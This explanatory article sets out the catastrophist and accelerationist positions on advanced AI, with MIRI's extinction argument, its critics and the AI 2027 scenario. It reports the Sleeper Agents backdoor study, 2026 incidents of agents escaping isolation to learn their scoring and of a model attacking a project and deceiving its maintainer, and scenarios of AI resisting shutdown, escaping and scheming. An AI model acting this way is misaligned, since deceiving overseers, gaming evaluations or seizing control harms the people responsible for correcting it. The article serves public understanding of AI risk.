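# Catastrophist and accelerationist views on the stakes of advanced AI

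## The dispute, its sides and its vocabulary

Catastrophists and accelerationists are the two loudest sides in the public argument over how fast to develop artificial intelligence. Catastrophists expect advanced AI, on its present course, to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity, and they want governments to halt or slow the work. Accelerationists expect it to bring cures, wealth and discoveries on an unprecedented scale. They think AI companies should move as fast as possible and that slowing them does more harm than good. Both sides believe the technology will remake the world, which many people who have joined the argument since 2023 doubt.

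### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do. A company could give such a system any job an employee now does from home on a laptop and get work of about the same quality.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs already have that kind of lead over the world champion, but only at chess, while a superintelligence would also have it in areas such as physics and military planning. Many people on both sides expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does further research. They disagree about how long that would take.

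Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks a system to fix code so that it passes a set of tests, and the system deletes the tests instead, that is a small failure of alignment. Catastrophists fear the same kind of failure in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term would include a world in which humanity lived permanently under machines it could not overrule, even if nobody had died, but not a terrible war from which civilisation recovered.

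P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put his at about 25 percent. Such numbers are less exact than they look, because people often don't say what period they mean or whether they are assuming that someone builds AGI.

### A common origin

Both camps have roots in the Extropians, a 1990s internet mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, its members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind; the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*; and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. (Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, which is also a major funder of AI safety work.) Members looked forward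 to the Singularity, the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence and change would become too fast for people to follow.

Yudkowsky is now the best-known catastrophist, but in the 1990s he was an accelerationist in all but name. In *LIST*, a message announcing a new mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) invited "Singularitarians" to pool their time, brains, influence and money to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He wanted only practical projects, so the rules barred subjects such as "whether a future is desirable in principle", and anyone who wanted to debate that could return to the Extropians. The rule was meant to keep a busy list on topic, but it is an early example of setting that question aside, a habit that critics such as the Cosmos Institute now complain of in both camps.

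Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The shift shows in the official purpose of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he and two others founded in July 2000. At first the purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By 2007 the wording had become "safe, stable and self-modifying", and in 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of "surviving future technological advances". The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants work on building superintelligence to stop.

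By then, people worried about advanced AI had already helped those building it. The technology investor Peter Thiel had funded the institute since the winter of 2005. In 2010, at a party after its annual conference, Yudkowsky introduced him to Legg and Demis Hassabis, the founders of DeepMind. Within weeks, according to Justen, Thiel gave them their first major investment. Google later bought the company. OpenAI was founded in 2015, again partly out of fear. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA, says that Elon Musk and other backers did not trust Google with the technology. In 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough, and founded Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started as safeguards against an earlier company, but they also increased the competition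 to build advanced AI.

The quarrel stayed inside these circles until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that week. Yudkowsky thought the letter didn't go far enough, and wrote in *TIME* that governments should shut down the largest training runs everywhere and be ready to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two months later Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but, unlike the letter, included no request that they stop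 anything.

A backlash followed, some of it from an online movement slightly older than ChatGPT. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 post by a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took up the cause in more businesslike terms. Fortune (2023) reported that by June 2023 he was urging everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

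In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Prospect, a British magazine, presented the affair as a contest between doomers on the board and accelerationists outside it. That reading became popular, but it fits the facts only loosely. The board publicly complained that Altman had not been candid with it. It did not mention the speed of research.

### The labels

The first person to apply "doomer" to people worried about AI is unknown. The word was already internet slang for a gloomy young person, one of several labels modeled on "boomer". Many catastrophists dislike it because their opponents chose it, often to mock them, and because it treats an estimate that new evidence might change as a kind of identity. It is also vague. Some people use it for anyone who thinks the risk deserves attention, and others only for those who put the odds of disaster at 80 percent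 or more. Amodei also objects to it because he hears it as an accusation that he wants to slow things down. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said on a podcast in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

People who still use the word reply, fairly, that the group has never settled on a name of its own. The group used "AI safety" for years, until the term came to cover work on bias and other more immediate problems. Yudkowsky then promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few people adopted it.

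"Decel", short for "decelerationist", has no known author either. The echo of "incel" is probably a deliberate insult, since Studio Dirt, a newsletter on internet culture, lists "safetycels" beside it among the labels in use around September 2023. By July 2024 the word was in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), which defines a decel as someone who thinks technologies such as AI are moving so fast that they will probably cause serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. This definition covers far more people than the catastrophists. The dictionary's example, from the website TechCrunch, says that the signatories of the pause letter still want new AI, only with more care.

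"Accelerationism" is the oldest of the three terms, and its meaning has nearly reversed. The word appears in a 1967 science fiction novel, but its modern use began in 2010, when the British critic of the idea Benjamin Noys applied it in a book to French philosophers of the 1970s who had suggested escaping capitalism by pushing its forces further instead of resisting them. Admirers of the idea then adopted his term, and a manifesto appeared in 2013. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines the result as a cultural movement that embraces technology in order to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". A right-wing branch also formed around the philosopher Nick Land, and Noys thinks that e/acc took its ideas from Land and from science fiction. On his account, the word resurfaced in the upper levels of the corporate world, where it now stands for deregulated technology and is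 compatible with the market that accelerationists once hoped to overcome. Violent far-right groups also use the word, to mean provoking social collapse. The "effective" in e/acc's full name plays on effective altruism, the movement for using evidence and reason to do the most good, many of whose members had begun working on or supporting AI safety.

### Who stands where in 2026

AFP's guide of September 2026 divides the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Its doomers are Yudkowsky, Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky and Tegmark have put the odds of catastrophe above 90 percent. The other three have given figures of 25 percent or less, and one of them, Amodei, is building the technology as fast as almost anyone. A person who sees one chance in five of disaster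 may well want strict regulation but does not expect disaster, so only Yudkowsky and Tegmark are catastrophists in the narrower sense of expecting catastrophe.

The other side, according to eNCA, includes Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on. They oppose regulation and accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that want rules that would crush their rivals. The guide points out that they also have money at stake. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that support friendly candidates in both parties, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match that spending. The guide also includes Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but for a different reason. He has argued for years that the existential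 danger is overblown, which a person can believe without thinking there is a duty to develop AI quickly.

The cautious middle consists mostly of large companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety and lobby in Washington for light regulation. OpenAI under Altman warns of AI's dangers while speeding up its development. Their position reflects convenience more than a third theory of what AI will do.

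This scheme leaves out researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who have worked for years on harms that AI already does, including biased policing software and the exploitation of workers who label data. Like catastrophists, they favour regulation. But they tend to think that talk of AGI is science fiction or a sales pitch, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* explains, and that it distracts from real victims. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and argue that catastrophists and accelerationists share a single ideology. Observers noticed early that the debate had more than two camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished worry about the far future from alarm over present-day chatbots and deepfakes. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023)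 warned against turning that division into a new binary, arguing that popular accounts caricature the "ethics" and "alignment" camps, whose members agree on a good deal.

Sceptics of superintelligence do not fall neatly on either side, so what a person expects of the technology is a poor guide to the policy that person will support. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", important in the way that electricity was, and reject both the utopia and the apocalypse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised claims that AGI is close, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he also calls for much more work on safety, arguing that even ten or twenty years is not a lot of time. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who wants faster development, was judging the models of 2025 when he dismissed the idea of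 imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

A newer group sees AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense, and has little interest in the predictions of either catastrophists or accelerationists. The writer Jasmine Sun called its members "AI populists" in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Most of them protest or vote against data centres, though there have been violent attacks, including a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house. Their cause has produced unusual alliances. The nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both campaigned against a bid by Sacks and his allies to penalise states that regulated AI, which failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Catastrophists have gained allies this way, though these allies do not necessarily share their fear of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research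 by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, in which the public ranked extinction below job losses and damage to human relationships among its worries about AI.

### Seven cases

Seven cases show the dispute in its most developed forms. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, presents the catastrophist argument at full length and without concessions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same year, gives dates for the developments catastrophists fear, so anyone can compare it with events. Andreessen's manifesto and that of the e/acc movement represent the accelerationists, who have made their case mainly through manifestos. A calculation that weighs the lives lost through delay against the risk of extinction puts the dispute in numbers and shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

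Amodei does not fit easily into either camp. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" that its institutions might be too immature to handle. His company kept building the technology he described. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that brings philosophy to bear on AI, criticizes both camps for lacking a long-run vision of the future worth aiming for once the dangers of the transition are past. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, offers an alternative to both camps. He takes the risk of extinction seriously but argues that survival is too low a goal.

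## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any company or government builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die, however good the builder's intentions. *The Problem*, a much shorter text from their institute, MIRI, makes the same case. MIRI wrote it independently of the book and posted it seven months earlier, so the points that appear in both are probably the ones the institute considers essential.

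MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Many other researchers are worried but much less certain. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

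The argument has five premises:

1. Engineers train modern AI systems and do not design them.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would get no second attempt.

The conclusion depends mainly on the middle three steps. If a superintelligence has the wrong goals, if those goals set it against people, and if it wins, then everyone dies no matter how engineers made it. The point about training gives a reason to expect wrong goals. The point about second attempts rules out repairing the technology and trying again, the usual remedy when a technology fails. Critics have attacked every step, but the most damaging objections concern the goals and the second attempt.

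### Trained, not designed

A modern AI system is a network of billions of numbers. The numbers start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. During training, a program measures how far the output is from the desired result, works out how a small change to each number would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write that program but not the numbers, and nobody can tell from reading the numbers why the finished system gives a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with traditional handcrafted software in *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that designing the learning algorithm is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution".

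Hardly anyone disputes this description, but critics say it proves little, since people breed dogs and raise children without understanding how their brains work, and usually know roughly what to expect. Researchers are also getting better at interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. MIRI grants that there has been real progress, but quotes Neel Nanda, who leads that work at Google DeepMind, calling it "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude that the field has the problem under control. Nanda wrote that in June 2024, a long time ago in this field.

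MIRI also argues that even very good tools would not let engineers isolate bad behaviour, because a network has no separate part for it that they could watch or remove. It says the same planning makes a system both useful and dangerous, and what looks like a grab for power in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another. Penalising dangerous-looking thoughts during training may only teach the system to hide them. MIRI's reply to the comparison with dogs is that a dog never becomes cleverer than its owner.

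### Wrong goals

MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to adopt the chosen goal at all. Folktales about wishes that go wrong illustrate the outer problem, but MIRI thinks developers are not yet skilled enough to face it, because they cannot reliably give a system any goal they choose.

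The main support for this is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. MIRI expects trained AI to acquire similar proxies, which match the intended goal during training but stop matching it once the system is capable enough to find new options. It adds that training a tiger not to eat you does not make the tiger share your wish to survive. The most important current method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a system for answers that human raters like. This already produces flattery, and MIRI thinks the method must fail when the work is too advanced for the raters to judge.

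Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but instead offers vague theory and long parables. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair. Developers can look ahead, pick out a bad trait for correction and show a system examples of good conduct, none of which evolution could do with animals. They also start with a system that has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and has a detailed picture of what people value before anyone trains it to act.

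MIRI concedes that deep learning is far less random than natural selection, but argues that it too finds simple solutions that are just good enough and builds on them. A system can also answer an ethics test exactly as its developers wish without having human values. These points show that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about a system's goals, but not that the goals will be bad. To argue that they will be, MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But training does not select goals at random, and how strongly it favours good ones is an empirical question.

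### Intelligence and goodness

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. It is the standard answer to people who hope that a superintelligence with bad goals would be wise enough to notice and change them. Making a chess program stronger, for example, does not change its goal of checkmate. In the best-known illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns everyone into paperclips even though it understands human morality perfectly well.

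The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong reading, which are easy to confuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds both in one sentence by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who wrote that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals. Armstrong probably meant the weak one, that few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean the strong one, that a very intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as any other. The weak reading is hard to deny, and it is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. But it doesn't show that bad goals are likely, so an argument for a 90 percent chance of catastrophe has to support that claim some other way.

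A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible. It rejects the idea that a system able to reflect on and improve itself would keep a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training. This is a good objection to the paperclip story, but it offers little reassurance, because a system that gave up paperclips might settle on another goal that left no room for people.

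Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and leading critic of the catastrophists, also separates intelligence from goals but draws the opposite conclusion from theirs. In a 2015 passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes, he wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He argued that stories of robots deposing their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines that would have no such urge unless somebody built it in. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he traced the fear partly to "a Nietzschean will to power". Catastrophists agree that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, but they think a system could seek power without one.

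### From almost any goal to conflict

MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which captures pieces and limits its opponent's options because that helps it win, without any hatred of the opponent. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because a system that gives up at each obstacle will never finish a long task. A system pursuing a goal is less likely to reach it if somebody switches the system off or gives it a different goal, so it has reason to prevent both. It also has reason to gather money, computers and influence, because they help with nearly any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

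From there MIRI sees several ways people could die. A superintelligence could use the matter and energy they live on for something else. It could remove them as rivals, if only because people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or they could die as a side effect of machines copying themselves at an exponential rate, which might give off enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI compares a superintelligence's indifference to people with a builder's indifference to the crabgrass on a construction site.

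Economists can object by citing Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that the law does not hold when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. For example, people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and they made many of the surplus horses into glue.

A better objection starts from Stockfish, which would play better on more hardware but never tries to get any, because it can only choose chess moves. A very capable AI given limited tasks might be just as harmless outside them. MIRI replies that companies instead want systems that pursue long projects in the real world and work around obstacles. It notes that OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models, was also more tenacious. MIRI seems right about what companies want, but its premise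 then depends partly on a prediction about which products they will build. The reply also leaves open how a system would behave if it had many modest aims, one of which was to leave people alone.

### Who would win

As a minimum for superintelligence, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects them to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. The book's middle chapters tell a story in which an AI named Sable escapes the company that made it and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict the real route, just as a beginner playing Stockfish can predict that they will lose but not which moves it will make.

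A public quarrel in autumn 2026 centred on this part of the argument. Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a debate in September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, but repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied at length in October, and Pinker replied again in November.

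Pinker first argues that catastrophists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to machines and ends in omniscience. He says any real intelligence is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, which take time however fast it thinks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He argues that the series will pass human beings at some point, and that nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just before then.

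Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022, when models could not add one trophy to two trophies, Pinker doubted that larger ones would overcome such failures. In 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Later models could do the sums, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids. Alexander also responds to the objection that intelligence is not one thing. He argues that mental abilities tend to correlate in humans, rats and primates, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at sonnets and political forecasting.

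Alexander makes a much stronger case in this exchange on whether AI will surpass people. But that does not show that intelligence can be turned into victory as quickly as MIRI imagines, and Pinker's remark about experiments is still a good objection here. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania and Pinker discuss a related doubt, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. MIRI accepts part of this. A car that is a hundred times faster does not make shopping a hundred times faster, because the time in the shop stays the same. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to work like the designers of space probes, who simulate a great deal and test very little, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, because experiments on them run quickly.

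A more practical objection is that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, reports that Pinker sees this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. MIRI similarly argues that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable before it struck. The dependence does give people time, since an AI that killed everyone before it could run power stations and chip factories would not survive either. But it protects people only while they do those jobs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate them.

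### One attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. MIRI thinks this method stops working once a failure could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which no one can repair once it has left. Tests on weaker systems are a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave, because a system that cannot take over has every reason to behave well until it can.

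There are early signs of such behaviour. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid the instructions from its evaluators and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. MIRI worries that people will conclude from such clumsy first attempts that all behaviour of this kind is harmless.

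Several readers think the premise depends on a leap in ability that its defenders have not justified. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, Collier complains of premises that "aren't fully explained" and thinks the case relies on an intelligence explosion that the book does little to defend. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem* disputes MIRI's claim that AI vastly outperforms people at a skill as soon as it has the skill at all. If AI instead takes several years to pull that far ahead, the commenter says, the case for an AI takeover becomes much more complicated. During those years people could use AI of roughly human ability to study alignment and check other systems, and they would see its failures while they could still correct them.

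Even if progress is smooth, some system must be the first that could win. If it differs only slightly from the one before, experience with the earlier system should be a fair guide. But if AI research by AI makes the difference very large, MIRI is probably right that the experience will not carry over. The strength of this premise therefore depends on the speed of progress, which is the subject of the dispute over *AI 2027*.

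### From premises to a probability

Someone can find every step plausible and still arrive at a figure well below MIRI's. Suppose a reader gives an 80 percent chance to each of four claims, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The claims are that the AI's goals will be wrong, that they will lead to conflict, that the AI will win, and that no warning will come in time for a second attempt. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 24 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require more than 97 percent for each claim.

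Yudkowsky has long distrusted this kind of multiplication. He thinks people who split a prediction into stages forget that the later stages become much more likely once the early ones have come true. MIRI adds that many paths lead to the same result, so the failure of one does not prevent it. Both points have some merit, but neither is enough to arrive at a figure of 97 percent.

Sympathetic reviewers tend to be less certain that everyone would die. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, agrees with the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Kraus (2025) titled his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives Alexander's estimates of the risk as one in five to one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".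 Pinker is right that no one can compute them from data, but the difference between one in four and nine in ten affects what a person should be willing to give up to avoid the danger.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of agents had joined in, after communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

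Also that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, attacking a real software project and trying to deceive its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

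Both cases fit the claim about goals quite well. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would break in to find out how they were being marked, and an interest in the marking is the sort of proxy that MIRI expects training to produce. The system in the British result could give the right answer about ethics and then act against it.

Sceptics think catastrophists read too much into such events. Discussing an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran interviewed about the rogue agents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), also thinks the real risks lie elsewhere. The known facts partly support them. The OpenAI agents seem to have been seeking information about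 a test, which is very different from seeking lasting power, and the British test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. People also found out in both cases. The incidents are good evidence that training leaves systems with aims their makers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that those aims lead systems to try to take control.

Research on training is mixed too. For *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas themselves, although the training had been about other people's problems. Training on documents about the company's principles and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results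 on separate audits.

This is some evidence against the claim that training only shapes surface behaviour. Some training carries over to situations that look quite different, and teaching the reasons for good conduct seems to work better than drilling the conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these models had no real chance to seize power, so the result doesn't show how a system would act if it had one. No behavioural experiment on a weaker model could meet that objection, which protects the argument from refutation. But it also means that a long run of good results would count for nothing, which seems too strong.

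Anthropic's own researchers do not regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. When the UK institute repeated its test, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. On this evidence, developers can influence a system's goals but not reliably, which supports MIRI's second premise as worded. The evidence does not support the much stronger claim that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly be lethal.

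### The demand for a halt

In an ostensible April Fool's post from April 2022, which Kraus recalls in his review, Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". In their book, he and Soares still do not expect anyone to solve alignment in time, but they are less resigned because they think governments could stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI believes alignment might take several generations of researchers, so it wants a very long delay.

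The demand has grown since the pause letter of March 2023, which asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. No pause followed, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed the letter with the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition would not cover other kinds of AI, but it has no end date and would last until someone showed that it was no longer necessary. The signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

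Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, worked the idea out in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what the largest models of 2025 needed, and monitored smaller ones. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, and submit it to inspection. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. People could keep using current AI that is safe. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's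 website, cites agreements on nuclear weapons as precedents.

MIRI most urgently asks for an "off switch", meaning the inspectors, records and chain of command that governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects quickly. It hopes that people who reject a full ban will at least support the off switch, because it would also help with smaller accidents.

Some people who fear extinction disagree with MIRI's strategy. In *Book Review*, Alexander (2025) recalls that when he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer and better-connected groups, it answered "moral clarity". He supports a global pause but, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, opposes a strategy centred on getting people to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason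 not to quit, though he admits his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they look.

The most serious objection to the treaty concerns the power it would give governments. To enforce it, they would have to know where all the large groups of AI chips are, decide what research people may do, and be willing to use force against a country that refused to comply. Critics fear that these powers would outlast the emergency or fall to a government that wanted them for other purposes. A leading state could also continue a secret project while the treaty held back its rivals. Robbins's fictional Rand makes the libertarian version of this objection, accusing Alexander of leading a crusade with "the state as its sword".

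Defenders of the treaty reply that no single government would hold these powers. Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI describe enforcement as the work of a defensive coalition, and give historical examples of enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Members that distrust one another would have good reason to watch for abuse. Defenders can also argue that a race to superintelligence concentrates power too, in whichever company or country wins. MIRI denies that anyone would win, because it expects a superintelligence to control whoever built it.

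This reply will satisfy people who already think extinction is likely, but someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably fear the inspectors more. The powers would probably have to grow as well. As better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, the limit would have to fall and inspections would have to reach ever smaller groups of machines. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

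## AI 2027 and the dispute over speed

The claim that humanity gets only one attempt at alignment is much stronger if AI improves quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast scenario month by month, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that ran to 2026. By his and his colleagues' account, he got many things wrong but predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in writing before they answer, all more than a year before ChatGPT was released. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND, and Scott Alexander, who turned the team's material into a story.

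Kokotajlo and Lifland never presented 2027 as a certainty. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but gives people a specific claim to test. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it shows roughly the single most likely course of events, and that the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

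### From coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever laboratory is in the lead. By early 2026, AI assistants speed up its research on better algorithms by about 50 percent. In March 2027, its Agent-3 system becomes a better programmer than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Even so, algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By then Chinese spies have stolen the previous model, so American officials worry that any delay would let China take the lead.

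In the AI 2027 scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies that think fifty times faster than humans and make about a year of progress every week. Agent-4 also has the wrong goals, for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky and Soares give, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, somebody leaks it to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

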